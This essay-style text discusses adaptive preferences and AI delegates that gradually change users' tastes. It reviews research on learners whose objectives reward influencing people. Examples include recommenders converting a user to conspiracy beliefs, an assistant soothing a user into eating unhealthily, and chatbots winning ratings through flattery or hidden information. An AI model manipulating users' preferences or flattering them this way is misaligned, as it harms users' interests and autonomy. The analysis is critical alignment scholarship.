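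Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, responds to the objection that adaptive preferences make preference satisfaction an untenable measure of well-being. In her view, the women in these examples mostly do not prefer their circumstances. They would choose something better if they knew about it and had the option, and that is why we think they are badly off. A preference-based theory can therefore explain what is wrong with Jayamma's pay without a list of objective goods.

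This seems right about Jayamma and Vasanti. It is less clear about someone who has never come across the better option, because saying she prefers it then means only that she would want it if she knew more. Baber's reply therefore depends on informed desires, and it doesn't support a company's reliance on satisfaction scores. A score partly measures the gap between what people expect and what they get, so it rises both when the picks improve and when people stop expecting much.

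Baber's point applies directly to delegates. Suppose Dana's taste is still 8 for folk and 6 for electronic. She asked her delegate for folk twice, but each time it went back to electronic within a week, so she gave up asking. Her listening record looks like Mira's, and she may tick "satisfied" in a survey because she no longer expects anything else. In the hidden-pick choices, however, she would choose folk 60 times in 100. Her taste has not adapted, and the delegate is failing her.

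Baber also argues that people who do acquire a taste for poor conditions are usually better off if they get what they now like. This is hard to deny in Mira's case, since an evening of electronic music is now worth more to her than an evening of folk. But it leaves open whether she is better off for having acquired the taste. In the table above, a delegate that read her correctly would have given her a better first year.

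### Harm to the user and gain to someone else

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development, agrees with Nussbaum that the definition of an adaptive preference must include some notion of a good life, but she keeps that notion minimal. Under her definition, quoted in LibreTexts, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing, and we don't think the person would have formed it in better conditions. Khader limits the definition to basic flourishing because people from different cultures agree more about that than about what makes a life excellent.

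Mira's preference does not meet the first condition, since nobody needs folk music to flourish at a basic level. It could still be adaptive by Elster's reversibility criterion, which affects how far to trust her ranking as evidence. Khader's definition helps a reviewer decide whether to worry about her.

Khader also warns of mistakes outsiders make when they look for adaptive preferences. They may blame a person's psychology for what is really a lack of options, as a reviewer would by deciding that Dana had lost interest in folk. They may also miss that the person is trading one good for another, or fail to recognise a good life unlike their own. If a customer's lunch orders stop for a month, a reviewer should consider whether she is fasting for religious reasons before concluding that her delegate has put her off food.

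Her definition has a weakness when applied to delegates, because its second condition was designed for poverty and oppression. A well-off person whose delegate orders him unhealthy meals still lives in conditions that are good for basic flourishing in nearly every respect. Unless his meals alone count as bad conditions, which stretches the phrase, his unhealthy preference is not adaptive on this account. A reviewer could sensibly drop the second condition and keep the first and third.

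Anita Superson, a feminist philosopher, tests desires that women form under oppression by asking whether satisfying them benefits someone else to the woman's detriment. A customer's relationship with a music company is far from oppression, but the test still suits an AI delegate, because the provider decides what the customer encounters and may profit from the result.

In the original story, Mira's company earns the same fee whatever she listens to. Suppose instead that electronic music costs it £1 a month per listener in royalties and folk costs £3. Her change of taste then saves the company £2 a month. Whether this comes at her expense depends on which of her valuations we use to measure her loss. Hearing electronic instead of folk is a gain of 4 points a month by her present valuations but a loss of 2 by those she started with. So the test cannot replace a theory of well-being, because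 we need one to determine what the person has lost.

Some cases are easier to judge. Suppose the provider of Ines's delegate earns a commission on the wine it sends when she has guests, which costs £14 a bottle, while the rest of her usual selection costs £10. Once she learned where her liking for the label came from, she no longer ranked it above the others. By her own informed judgement, she was paying an extra £4 a bottle for nothing, and part of that went to the provider. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers who gave up their sponsored book after learning of the sponsorship were in a similar position. The majority kept theirs, and it is not obvious that they lost anything by the sponsor's gain.

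Profiting from someone's taste isn't wrong in itself, since bakers profit from people's taste for bread. A harmless business model doesn't show that the user is fine, either. Nobody gained from the delegate's mistake about Mira's dinner party, but she may have lost her taste for folk music because of it. Asking who profits is more useful for deciding where to look. A provider that saves money when tastes shift has little reason to find out whether they shifted, and it holds the records that anyone else would need to find out.

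### When fitting one's wants to the world is wise

Breakey thinks the literature has been unfair to adaptation. Stoic and Epicurean philosophers held that happiness depends on having wants one can satisfy, so it is wise to drop the others. Someone who keeps wanting the unattainable faces disappointment when they try for it and anxiety about things beyond their control. Wanting can be unpleasant in itself, like an itch. A hopeless pursuit also takes time and effort the person needs for other things. Breakey calls losing such wants Hellenistic adaptation. It can be deliberate or nearly unconscious, but the person must at some level have noticed that they are not getting what they want and see no reason to expect better.

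On this account, the fox does worse than Breakey's wise person, who changes their wants to fit the facts. The fox tells himself the grapes are sour, which would make them undesirable to anyone, so he is changing his view of the facts to fit his wants.

An AI delegate can help someone adapt wisely. Lena has coeliac disease and can no longer eat ordinary bread. Her delegate orders good food that she can eat, and after a year she no longer misses bread, though she still believes it is delicious. It would be perverse to discount her satisfaction because her options shaped it.

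Mira's case is different because folk was always within her reach, she wasn't frustrated, and she had no pointless pursuit to give up. So even if Breakey is right, his argument doesn't justify her change of taste. It would apply better if the company had dropped folk from its catalogue and she had then stopped wanting it. Adapting would have been wise in that case, but that wouldn't excuse the company for imposing a limit it could have lifted.

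The Stoics had another reason for dropping wants, and it counts against adapting to a delegate. Breakey quotes Epictetus, who taught that anyone with the power to grant or withhold what you want is your master. A person who comes to want only what her delegate supplies becomes dependent on its provider. Mira's dependence is mild, because she could play electronic music herself for 1 point of effort a month. If the provider doubled its price, dependence would be more serious for someone who had forgotten how to find music at all.

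Breakey limits his defence. A preference that someone formed to suit their circumstances is a good reason for them to accept or refuse something for themselves, but a poor reason for deciding what opportunities other people should have, because others may not be in those circumstances. To assume otherwise repeats the fox's mistake of moving from "it was unwise for me to want this" to "this is not worth wanting".

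Companies can make this mistake without noticing. Mira's liking for electronic music is a good reason to play it to her tonight. But if many listeners came to like it the way she did, the fact that thousands seem happy with it is not a good reason to start new listeners on it. A model trained on everyone's data to predict what newcomers want will make this mistake unless its builders prevent it.

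His argument also bears on what a company should do when it discovers its error. People's wants adapt to what they have good reason to expect, and Breakey, following Jeremy Bentham, thinks institutions should respect those expectations. If the company switched Mira to folk overnight to correct the error, she would get 5 points a month from the evening instead of 9. She would lose something she reasonably expected to keep, through no fault of her own.

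Donald Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences, on which Breakey draws, is more general. Bruckner accepts preferences that people didn't acquire autonomously, so long as they could keep them autonomously. He counts a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. Breakey adds that people will usually endorse wants they adopted for the sake of happiness, unless they were mistaken about what would make them happy. He takes an example from Epictetus, who described girls of fourteen learning that men valued them for pleasure and building their hopes on their looks. If the girls knew how briefly that would last and what else was open to them, they would probably not endorse those hopes.

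Mira would probably endorse her taste if someone asked her. The best reply to Bruckner is that she would be answering while still living with the delegate's picks, as in the disclosure test. Terlazzo suggests a stronger condition, calling preferences adaptive when the people who have them would be very unlikely to want them after careful reflection and in better circumstances. Anybody's circumstances could be better, so for this test Mira's need only match the baseline, with the mix of music she would have come across without the delegate.

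### Whether an adaptive origin matters

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are bad for people, their being adaptive cannot be the reason. He takes no position on whether they are bad for people.

Two hypothetical colleagues, Paul and Priya, both eat fried food for lunch every day and prefer it to anything else. Paul's AI delegate got him used to it, while Priya tried every kitchen in the neighbourhood and settled on it herself. Whatever the food does to Paul's heart, it does to Priya's too. Once we know how the lunches affect them and how much they enjoy the food, learning how each came to like it doesn't seem to change how good the lunches are for them.

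One reply is that the origin of a preference is evidence about whether the person would enjoy something else more. Priya has tried the nearby kitchens, so her preference is evidence that none of them would please her more. Paul hasn't, so he may be missing a lunch that he would enjoy more. Dorsey could accept this and say that the problem is then Paul's inexperience, which he would share with someone who had never used a delegate but had never been curious about food. That seems correct, so a reviewer who learns that a taste is adaptive has reason to check what the person is missing, but doesn't yet know that the person is worse off.

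Another reply is that Paul could reasonably object that the company changed his tastes without asking him, even if the change turned out well. Similarly, you could complain if a guest rearranged your kitchen while you were out, even if the new arrangement suited you better. But that complaint is about the lack of consent, and it can be justified when the person is no worse off. Separating it from a complaint about being worse off helps a company respond. The company may owe Mira an explanation and a choice, but no compensation for lost enjoyment.

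### Overruling a satisfied user

If satisfaction can mislead people about what is good for them, others might feel entitled to overrule their preferences. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that this can violate. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions, and secondary recognition respect means treating them as authorities on their own good.

Nussbaum protects people's freedom to choose by asking governments to provide opportunities without requiring anyone to use them, so a person with enough food remains free to fast. Terlazzo argues that she fails to protect respect for people's own judgment, because a state that adopts a list of what makes a life fully human tells citizens who reject an item, even after careful thought, that they are wrong about their own lives.

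On Terlazzo's reconstruction, Nussbaum treats a preference as adaptive when deprivation has left someone unable to value an item on her list of central capabilities. Two women, one who went to school and one who had no chance to, might both believe after long reflection that girls should not go. If adaptive preferences require deprivation, only the second woman's view is suspect. It stays suspect however carefully she thinks it over, because she can show that she has overcome the deprivation only by changing her mind, which Terlazzo says adds insult to injury.

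A check on a delegate can easily fall into the same trap. If the company counted Mira as recovered only once she ranked folk first again, no amount of listening and reflection could show that she really likes electronic music. An offer test avoids this if the company accepts in advance that either outcome may be her real preference.

Terlazzo's argument about secondary respect concerns states. She allows that individuals may think each other wrong about the good without disrespect, since states owe every citizen an equal standing that friends do not owe each other. A company falls somewhere between a state and a friend. Mira can cancel her subscription more easily than she can give up her citizenship, but her delegate acts on its assessment of her every evening, and the same company may be doing this for millions of people. Classifying her ranking as distorted and giving it no weight would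 be disrespectful even if the delegate kept playing whatever she asked for.

The charge of paternalism has less force against a delegate's provider than against a government, however, because the provider is already choosing for Mira. Leaving the picks unchanged also affects her taste, by keeping it where the misreading of one dinner put it. The company should therefore be open about what it does and let her decide. According to LibreTexts, Khader would have a development worker talk with the people concerned to find out how the suspect preference affects their lives, and then look for a way forward with them. For Mira, this could mean telling her what the company does and then offering to put some folk back into her evenings.

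Terlazzo's own account also needs somebody to judge what a person would want in better circumstances, and which circumstances are better. She proposes that lists like Nussbaum's could serve as guides to what usually prevents people from forming thoughtful preferences, without claiming that the items are good in themselves. That removes some of the disrespect but not the risk of guessing wrong about a particular person, so where the person can try the alternative, trying it is better than predicting what they would want.

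### Diets, friends and political reading

Mira's case seems harmless largely because it is about music. Breakey cites the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, who distinguishes wants, which adjust to circumstances, from needs, which don't. This distinction helps with the harder domains, where a taste may adapt while a need stays the same.

| What narrows | Need that stays the same | Getting the old option back | Other people affected |
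|---|---|---|---|
| Music | None obvious | Easy | Hardly anyone |
| Diet | Nutrition | Easy, though damage to health may last | Anyone who shares the meals |
| Circle of friends | Company, and help in a crisis | Possible only if the friends are still willing | The friends |
| Political reading | An accurate idea of public affairs | Easy, though beliefs may persist | Fellow citizens |

The theories disagree most clearly about diet. A delegate that learns which three dishes a man never sends back may bring him to prefer those three. He enjoys them and wants them, and perhaps he would keep wanting them if he knew how it happened, but his body still needs the same vitamins. Khader's first condition applies to him, though not to Mira. Unlike in most cases, a reviewer can also get evidence from outside the person's preferences, such as a blood test. The narrowing may still be harmless. Omar's taste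 also adapted to his mild lunches, which have less salt than he used to eat.

Friendships are harder to restore. Suppose Yusuf's delegate answers his invitations, and has declined most of them since he cancelled several evenings during one busy month. A year later he sees only two friends, tells the delegate that he is happy, and means it. Mira can go back to folk music whenever she likes, but Yusuf's other friends have stopped inviting him, so an offer test depends partly on them as well as on the company. Breakey suggests that people who cannot adapt tend to fall into resignation, and that the limits of adaptation may show which needs are basic. If Yusuf says that he likes his quiet evenings, he may have discovered something about himself, but if he says that he doesn't mind them, a reviewer should ask whether he has given up on anything. His friends also lost something, which no theory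 of Yusuf's own well-being would take into account.

Political reading seems to need an objective theory, since a reader can be wholly satisfied with a false picture of the world. But this is also where people disagree most about what a good selection would contain, so a company that decided its readers' politics had adapted, and corrected them, would plainly show the disrespect that Terlazzo describes. The company can check for narrowing without judging anyone's politics by seeing whether readers know the main facts that all sides accept, and whether they can describe an opposing view in terms its supporters would recognise. A reader who can do both and still prefers one newspaper has an ordinary taste. One who can't do either may be worse informed than he thinks, and that affects others because he votes. Breakey's limit is relevant here, as a preference that suits its holder may be a poor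 guide to what other people should have. That is a reason to care about what readers encounter, but it doesn't justify discounting anyone's vote.

### Questions that decide the verdict

Most of the disagreement is over four questions about a satisfied user. Theo, the second user in the table, has a delegate that orders his dinners and earns a commission from one restaurant chain. Over a year he has come to prefer that chain's salty, rather expensive food. The company told him about the commission and gave him two months of other dinners at no extra effort to him, and he then went back to the chain. His blood pressure has risen, and his doctor blames the salt.

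| Question | Theory or test that relies on it | Mira | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they enjoy what they get, and want it? | Pleasure, actual desires | Yes | Yes |
| Would they keep it after a fair try of the alternatives, knowing how the taste arose? | Informed desires, Bruckner, Terlazzo | Unknown | Yes |
| Does it leave their basic needs and abilities intact? | Objective goods, Khader | Yes, if she can still choose for herself | No |
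| Does someone else gain at their expense? | Superson | No | Yes, if he would be better off with other food |

The company lacks the second answer for Mira and can get it by offering her folk music. If she stays with electronic, it is hard to find any theory on which she is badly served now. If she returns to folk, the company has been giving her music she likes less than the folk it could have given her.

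More evidence of that kind won't settle Theo's case. He has had his fair try and made an informed choice that is bad for his heart. Someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfying informed desires will say the delegate serves him, at least if Theo took his blood pressure into account when he chose, while someone who thinks health is good for people whatever they want will say it doesn't. Dorsey's point also applies, because the salt would do the same damage to a man who had liked such food since childhood.

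The answers bear on different decisions the provider has to make, though. Theo's informed choice is a strong reason to keep ordering the dinners he asks for. The harm to his health is a reason not to make those dinners the default for new customers, and to tell him what a less salty order would probably change, going by the doctor's readings. The commission gives the provider a financial interest in his taste, which it could remove by ranking restaurants as if none of them paid.

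## Choosing which of the user's preferences a learner should serve

Theo's provider can judge his dinners case by case, but a value learner needs a score to try to raise every day for every user. Whoever defines that score for Mira has to decide whether to base it on the preferences she had when she signed up, her current preferences, which rank electronic first, or the preferences she would have developed without the delegate.

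Most methods for learning from people assume that each person has one fixed set of preferences, so they don't address which preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley, drops that assumption and compares eight possible objectives for the learner.

### A decision process in which rewards can change

Engineers often model a system's repeated choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives every step a number. They look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

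Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ, each covering everything in the person that affects how they judge a step, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can now change the person as well as the world. In Mira's case, the action is what the delegate plays this month, and her three cognitive states correspond to her starting, drifted and adapted valuations. Six months of electronic music take her to the adapted state.

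In this model, a person's preferences in any state can be used to evaluate any step, including steps the person lives through in a different state. For example, Mira's January preferences apply to what the delegate plays in October, even if she disagrees with them by then.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Mira's taste as one more fact about the world, and using a single reward function that depends on it, usually amounts to judging each month by the taste she has that month. That is only one of the eight scores, and a doubtful one. They also prove that once developers have chosen a score, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with fixed rewards by including the whole history in the state. Changing preferences therefore don't make the mathematics impossible, but developers still have to choose the score, which is the hard part.

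The reward functions in the model represent what the best available learning method would infer from a person in a given state, including biases and passing moods, rather than the person's true wishes. The model assumes that developers know all these functions and how they change, though no company has this knowledge. The problems below arise even under this assumption, so collecting more data would not remove them.

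### Alice, Bob and Derek

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules what she wants now, and if it obeys, her first request was pointless.

Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually urging her to eat well. It therefore helps her come to eat fast food without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

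In the second case, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. Each version of Bob assigns a reward to each action.

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob never wants to see the videos, even if he should come to believe them. The converted Bob always wants them, even if he should stop believing. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, which means that no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have:

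there is no policy π such that, for every reachable θ, π maximises the expected total of Rθ

Mira's situation is ambiguous too, because her starting and drifted valuations favour folk every month but her adapted valuations favour electronic. A change of taste alone does not create ambiguity. If the delegate had raised her liking for folk from 8 to 10, every valuation would still put folk first.

The third case adapts an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He never pursues it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he gets what he wanted most but is miserable as a poet.

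### Eight scores for the same year

Suppose one delegate plays Mira nothing but folk for a year and another plays nothing but electronic. The table shows the scores for both. In the formulas, r(θ, t) is the reward for step t as judged from state θ, and Σ is the sum over all steps. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Always folk | Always electronic |
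|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | 96 | 90 |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | 96 | 108 |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | 96 | 72 |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ r(θ, t), with each θ weighted by its probability at step t without the system | 96 | 78 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | 96, if the policy qualifies | Ruled out |
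| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | 8 in month 1 | 6 in month 1 |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen state θ* | 96 by starting valuations, 60 by adapted | 72 by starting valuations, 108 by adapted |
| ParetoUD | No single total; every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as having no system | Passes | Fails |

Over this year, only the final reward clearly favors electronic, though the privileged reward also does if someone picks the adapted valuations. Each of the eight also has a weakness in another case or over a longer period.

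### Judging each month as it comes

The case for the real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever earned reward, already work roughly like this when the reward is a click, because the click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

A system that maximises the real-time reward will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. Showing him videos earns −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100 over three steps, whereas leaving him alone earns 30. For Mira, the outcome also depends on how far ahead the system plans.

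| Months | Always folk | Always electronic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96 | 90 |
| 18 | 144 | 144 |
| 24 | 192 | 198 |

Electronic music has made up for its poor start by month 18, and from then on changing her taste pays.

Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently under it than under a system that does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring policy influences the person. This is broader than some earlier definitions, which counted only systems that could raise their score directly by changing the person and treated other changes as accidental side effects. The broader definition seems more useful for someone like Mira, whose delegate never aimed to change her.

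They also prove a theorem about long horizons for a simplified case. The person has two reward functions, one action in one reachable state switches the first to the second, and nothing switches it back. If some policy gets more reward per step on average under the second function than the best policy that never makes the switch, then the real-time reward always creates an influence incentive over a long enough horizon. Any loss from switching happens once while the gain keeps accumulating, so even a small gain eventually outweighs the loss. The theorem does not establish whether the new preference is any good.

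They also discuss a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whichever task they have been doing. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy than one who likes delivering plates. A robot partner that maximises the real-time reward could therefore block the plates until the player gives up on them and comes to like handling onions. As with the fox, the player's preference would change because an option was removed, but here the robot has an incentive to remove it.

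Someone could accept all this and say that if the numbers are right, Bob should become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding up rewards this way assumes a point means the same to each version of a person. The 18-month figure depends heavily on that assumption. If a point on Mira's adapted scale were worth a tenth less than one on her starting scale, her 9 would count as 8.1, and electronic would not catch up with folk until month 126. Letting the original Bob make his −100 more negative, so that conversion never gives the higher total, doesn't help either, because the converted Bob could raise his 100 in reply, and so on forever.

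Maximising the real-time reward can even lead to a policy that is not optimal under any of the person's reward functions. Suppose that six months of electronic made Mira miss folk so much that she valued it at 12. She would rank a full year of folk first under either valuation. Yet six months of electronic followed by six of folk would score 36 + 72 = 108, against 96 for folk throughout, so a system maximising this score would withhold folk for the first six months.

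### Judging the year by the taste it leaves

People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is the reason to judge everything by the preferences they end up with. But this rule leaves a system completely free to influence a person, because only the preferences that result from the influence are used to judge it. Converting Bob is then the best choice even if the system plans only one step ahead, because Bob is already a believer when he judges the conversion.

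This score rewards a learner for producing adaptive preferences. Suppose a company has 1,000 listeners who all start like Mira. It plays folk to half of them and electronic to the other half, and in December it asks everyone how much they valued the year's music. The folk group reports 8 points a month and the electronic group 9. The company didn't ask in January, so its learner trains only on the December answers and plays electronic to the next thousand listeners. By the taste they had when they signed up, each of those listeners loses 24 points that year.

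The problem gets worse if the company asks users how much better the music was than the other genre. The electronic group now prefers its own genre by 4 points, and the folk group prefers folk by at most 2. If the electronic group's opinion of folk had stayed at 8, its margin would be only 1 point. The other 3 points come from people thinking less of music they no longer hear, so most of the learner's reward comes from something close to sour grapes.

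Companies commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the final reward, because people judge each answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can win these comparisons by flattering the reader or hiding information. When users fill in a satisfaction survey after a year with a delegate, the delegate has had far more time to influence them.

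Under this score, the best policy for Derek encourages him to write poetry until the last step and then stops, presumably because he is ambitious again when he looks back, and so approves of the miserable years.

### Judging everything by the taste at the start

Carroll and colleagues argue that judging everything by a person's initial preferences can still give a system reason to change those preferences, and can lead to two kinds of influence.

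The first problem is lock-in, where a system optimised for a person's initial preferences keeps those preferences from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The policy that best satisfies them is to keep showing him conspiracy videos and, if he stops believing, to convert him back. In the cooking game, a robot partner to someone who likes only plates would stop them from ever trying an onion. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial wishes might likewise encourage unhealthy thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

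Retraining may not help. If a company learned Mira's preferences again after her year with the electronic delegate, it would find her choosing electronic 69 times in 100 and conclude that she should have more of it.

The second kind moves the person away from their initial preferences, as happens to Derek. The assistant serves his initial ambition by making him a poet, but becoming one makes him hate the life. His present self rates each step as a poet at −10, but that rating doesn't affect this score.

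Still, the initial reward would have protected Mira from the misread dinner if the company had recorded her taste correctly beforehand. Its fault is that it treats a change the delegate caused the same as one she would have gone through anyway.

### Judging by the taste she would have had

The natural shifts reward addresses that fault by using the baseline. It scores months 1 to 6 with Mira's starting valuations and months 7 to 12 with her drifted valuations, which gives electronic 36 + 42 = 78 points and folk 96. If similar listeners had come to prefer electronic on their own, this reward would reflect that change, but the initial reward would not.

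The baseline is not necessarily a good guide, though. If someone would never have come across jazz on their own, the score gives no credit for their discovering it, however much they would love it. The score doesn't help Derek either. He stays ambitious if left alone, so his baseline preferences still favor his becoming a poet.

The constrained real-time reward goes further by forbidding all influence on the person's preferences. It selects the policy the person enjoys most at the time, from among those that leave their preferences on their natural course. Even the folk delegate may fail this condition. Mira's liking for electronic would have risen to 7 without a delegate. If a year of nothing but folk held it at 6, the delegate would have influenced her, even though she ranks folk first in both cases. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy that meets the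 condition is to do nothing. Replacing the ban with a penalty or a cap on influence makes the approach more practical.

### Looking only one step ahead

The gains from influencing a user often take time to appear, so some researchers suggest that systems should not plan ahead at all. Mira's example shows why this might work. A real-time learner that plans six months ahead or less has nothing to gain from changing her taste, because her taste would change only in month 7. One that plans 12 months ahead could discover the change but would lose more than it gained by making it, while one that plans 24 months ahead would make it.

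Other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, are worthwhile only over short horizons, because clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a horizon long enough to remove clickbait could also let a system discover how to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues also construct an example in which influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons, from 6 to 15 steps.

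A myopic score also doesn't prevent a system from changing people by accident. Mira's original delegate only predicted what she would like next, and her taste changed anyway. In month 13, a myopic learner with perfect knowledge of her current taste would keep playing electronic music because it is worth 9 to her and folk is worth 5.

### Trusting one version of the person

A company could instead choose one version of a person and use that version's preferences throughout. Theories of well-being can suggest which version to choose. Someone who holds an informed-desire theory might pick the valuations Mira would have after a fair sample of both genres. Carroll and colleagues put in this group AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The quality of this score depends on the choice of version. Even a good choice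 can backfire, because serving one version may turn the person into another, as with Derek.

They also argue that the reward functions alone can't show which version of a person to trust. In their example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired, which would energise her, or leave her alone. When tired, she doesn't want nudges, but when energised, she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. Her reward functions assign the same values as Bob's.

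| Who judges | Leave Diana alone | Nudge her |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Many people would side with the original Bob and with the energised Diana. If they are right, no score that uses only these numbers can be right in both cases. A developer could add more information to the model, but would first have to know which facts matter and how to get them from people. This is close to Elster's conclusion that we can't judge a preference without knowing its history. A delegate that stores only a ranking for each user doesn't keep that history.

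### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which avoids choosing between versions of the person. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as having no system under every reachable reward function. ParetoUD selects any such policy that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another.

Without a delegate, Mira would choose folk for herself, at a cost of 1 point a month in effort. If a delegate plays electronic for a share x of her listening and folk for the rest, the conditions are:

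starting valuations: 8 − 2x ≥ 8 − 1

drifted valuations: 8 − x ≥ 8 − 1

adapted valuations: 5 + 4x ≥ 5 − 1

The first condition is the strictest and limits electronic music to half of her listening. Her starting valuations favour no electronic music and her adapted valuations favour the full half, so every share from zero to a half qualifies under ParetoUD.

The rule allows some electronic only because the delegate saves her the effort of choosing. If that effort counted for nothing, the rule would allow no electronic, and if it counted for 2 points a month, it would allow electronic all year. So the rule gives a delegate more freedom with people who find choosing tiresome, and they are probably the most likely to sign up.

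This rule ignores timing, although it seems the most cautious of the eight. Playing electronic for six months and then folk for six passes under every fixed valuation. By Mira's starting valuations, it scores 84, the same as choosing folk herself. But her valuations change during the year, and she would hear folk just after losing her taste for it. Judged by her valuations each month, the year would score 36 + 30 = 66, or a little more if her taste recovered, compared with 84 on her own.

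The result also depends on the date the company uses as its starting point. Suppose a new provider takes over in month 13 and applies the same rule. Without a delegate, Mira would now play electronic for herself, which is worth 9 − 1 = 8 by her adapted valuations. By those valuations, a new delegate is acceptable only if 5 + 4x ≥ 8, so it must play electronic at least three quarters of the time. The same rule allowed at most half at the start, but it would now protect the taste that the first delegate produced.

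### From preferences to roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant because they change with time and context. They think people construct preferences from their reasons and values. Learning a reward function may suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. For other tasks, they propose that developers aim for standards appropriate to the system's role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

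An AI's role can justify one kind of influence on a user's preferences and not another, even when the rewards are identical. Diana is using a personal trainer, and part of a trainer's job is to encourage people who don't feel like exercising. Bob is using a video service, and people don't expect one to convert them to conspiracy theories.

It helps with Mira too, up to a point. A friend who chose her music would probably not switch her to electronic for good because of one dinner party, at least not without asking. But people expect different things from someone choosing music, depending on the role. A hotel pianist plays what the guests like, while a radio presenter might be there to broaden their taste. A provider could pick whichever role excused what its delegate was already doing, which is a good reason to give listeners a say in the standard. Even with an agreed standard, a trainer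 has to decide how hard to push, and that depends partly on what Diana would think of it, so her preferences still count as evidence.

### Drop anchor or chase the horizon

Alice's dispute with herself is an example of what Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the Anchoring Problem. A personalised AI advisor that helps people live by their own values can "drop anchor" and preserve the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever the user now believes or aspires to. Dropping anchor roughly corresponds to the initial reward, and chasing the horizon to the real-time or myopic reward.

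Lang imagines an advisor that keeps two models, one of the user as they are now and one of the person they hope to become. If the user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered, the advisor gives the answer most likely to narrow the gap between the two. It has to be able to revise both models, because aspirations change. Aspirations can also be vague or contradictory from the start.

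The advisor must distinguish a lapse of will from a real change of mind. Lang proposes that it reason with the user instead of deciding alone. It should point out conflicts between what they say, what they aspire to and what they do, and sometimes ask directly whether they are giving in or reconsidering. It should not accept a radical change of course without an equally radical justification, such as an experience that transformed the user's outlook.

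This seems better for Alice than any fixed score, because she can help settle whether she is giving in or has changed her mind about her health. Lang concedes that the advisor must be competent in every area of philosophy, which is a demanding requirement. A delegate that only had to ask Alice about lunch would probably need less competence.

Mira's case fits less well. She signed up for less effort and wasn't trying to become a particular kind of listener. Her behaviour can't easily contradict her words, since the delegate produces most of it. Her taste also changed gradually, and Lang observes that values can shift so slowly that people don't notice until something prompts them. A check for radical changes from one month to the next would miss this, but a comparison with her first month would catch it. The delegate would have to keep its original model of her and occasionally interrupt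 her with a question, which would require a little of the effort she signed up to avoid.

Conversation can also influence people. *Constructive Alignment*, which treats alignment as governing how preferences develop, reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences partly creates them. It argues that the resulting changes should be ones the person endorses on reflection, grounded in good information and free of manipulation. It also divides preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. These layers describe Alice's case well, since her want for fast food conflicts with a goal about her health, but someone still has to decide when a want should override a goal.

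### When anchoring lowers welfare

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to ask what happens when an assistant anchors people to their past values. Their model has three moving parts. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would suit the user's circumstances best. For a single user, each changes continuously:

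rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The user's values move towards the assistant's picture of them at speed α and towards the user's circumstances at speed w. The assistant updates its picture at speed λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences the user's values, not how well it serves the user.

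If circumstances change at a steady pace, the user's values settle at a constant distance behind:

lag = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps

In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, the user is 40 steps behind at the default settings (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), compared with 20 steps without any pull from the assistant. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. Welfare in the model falls as the values that guide a person's actions move away from E, whether the person or the assistant is acting. They prove that a stronger pull always increases the total error, so the best fixed strength is zero.

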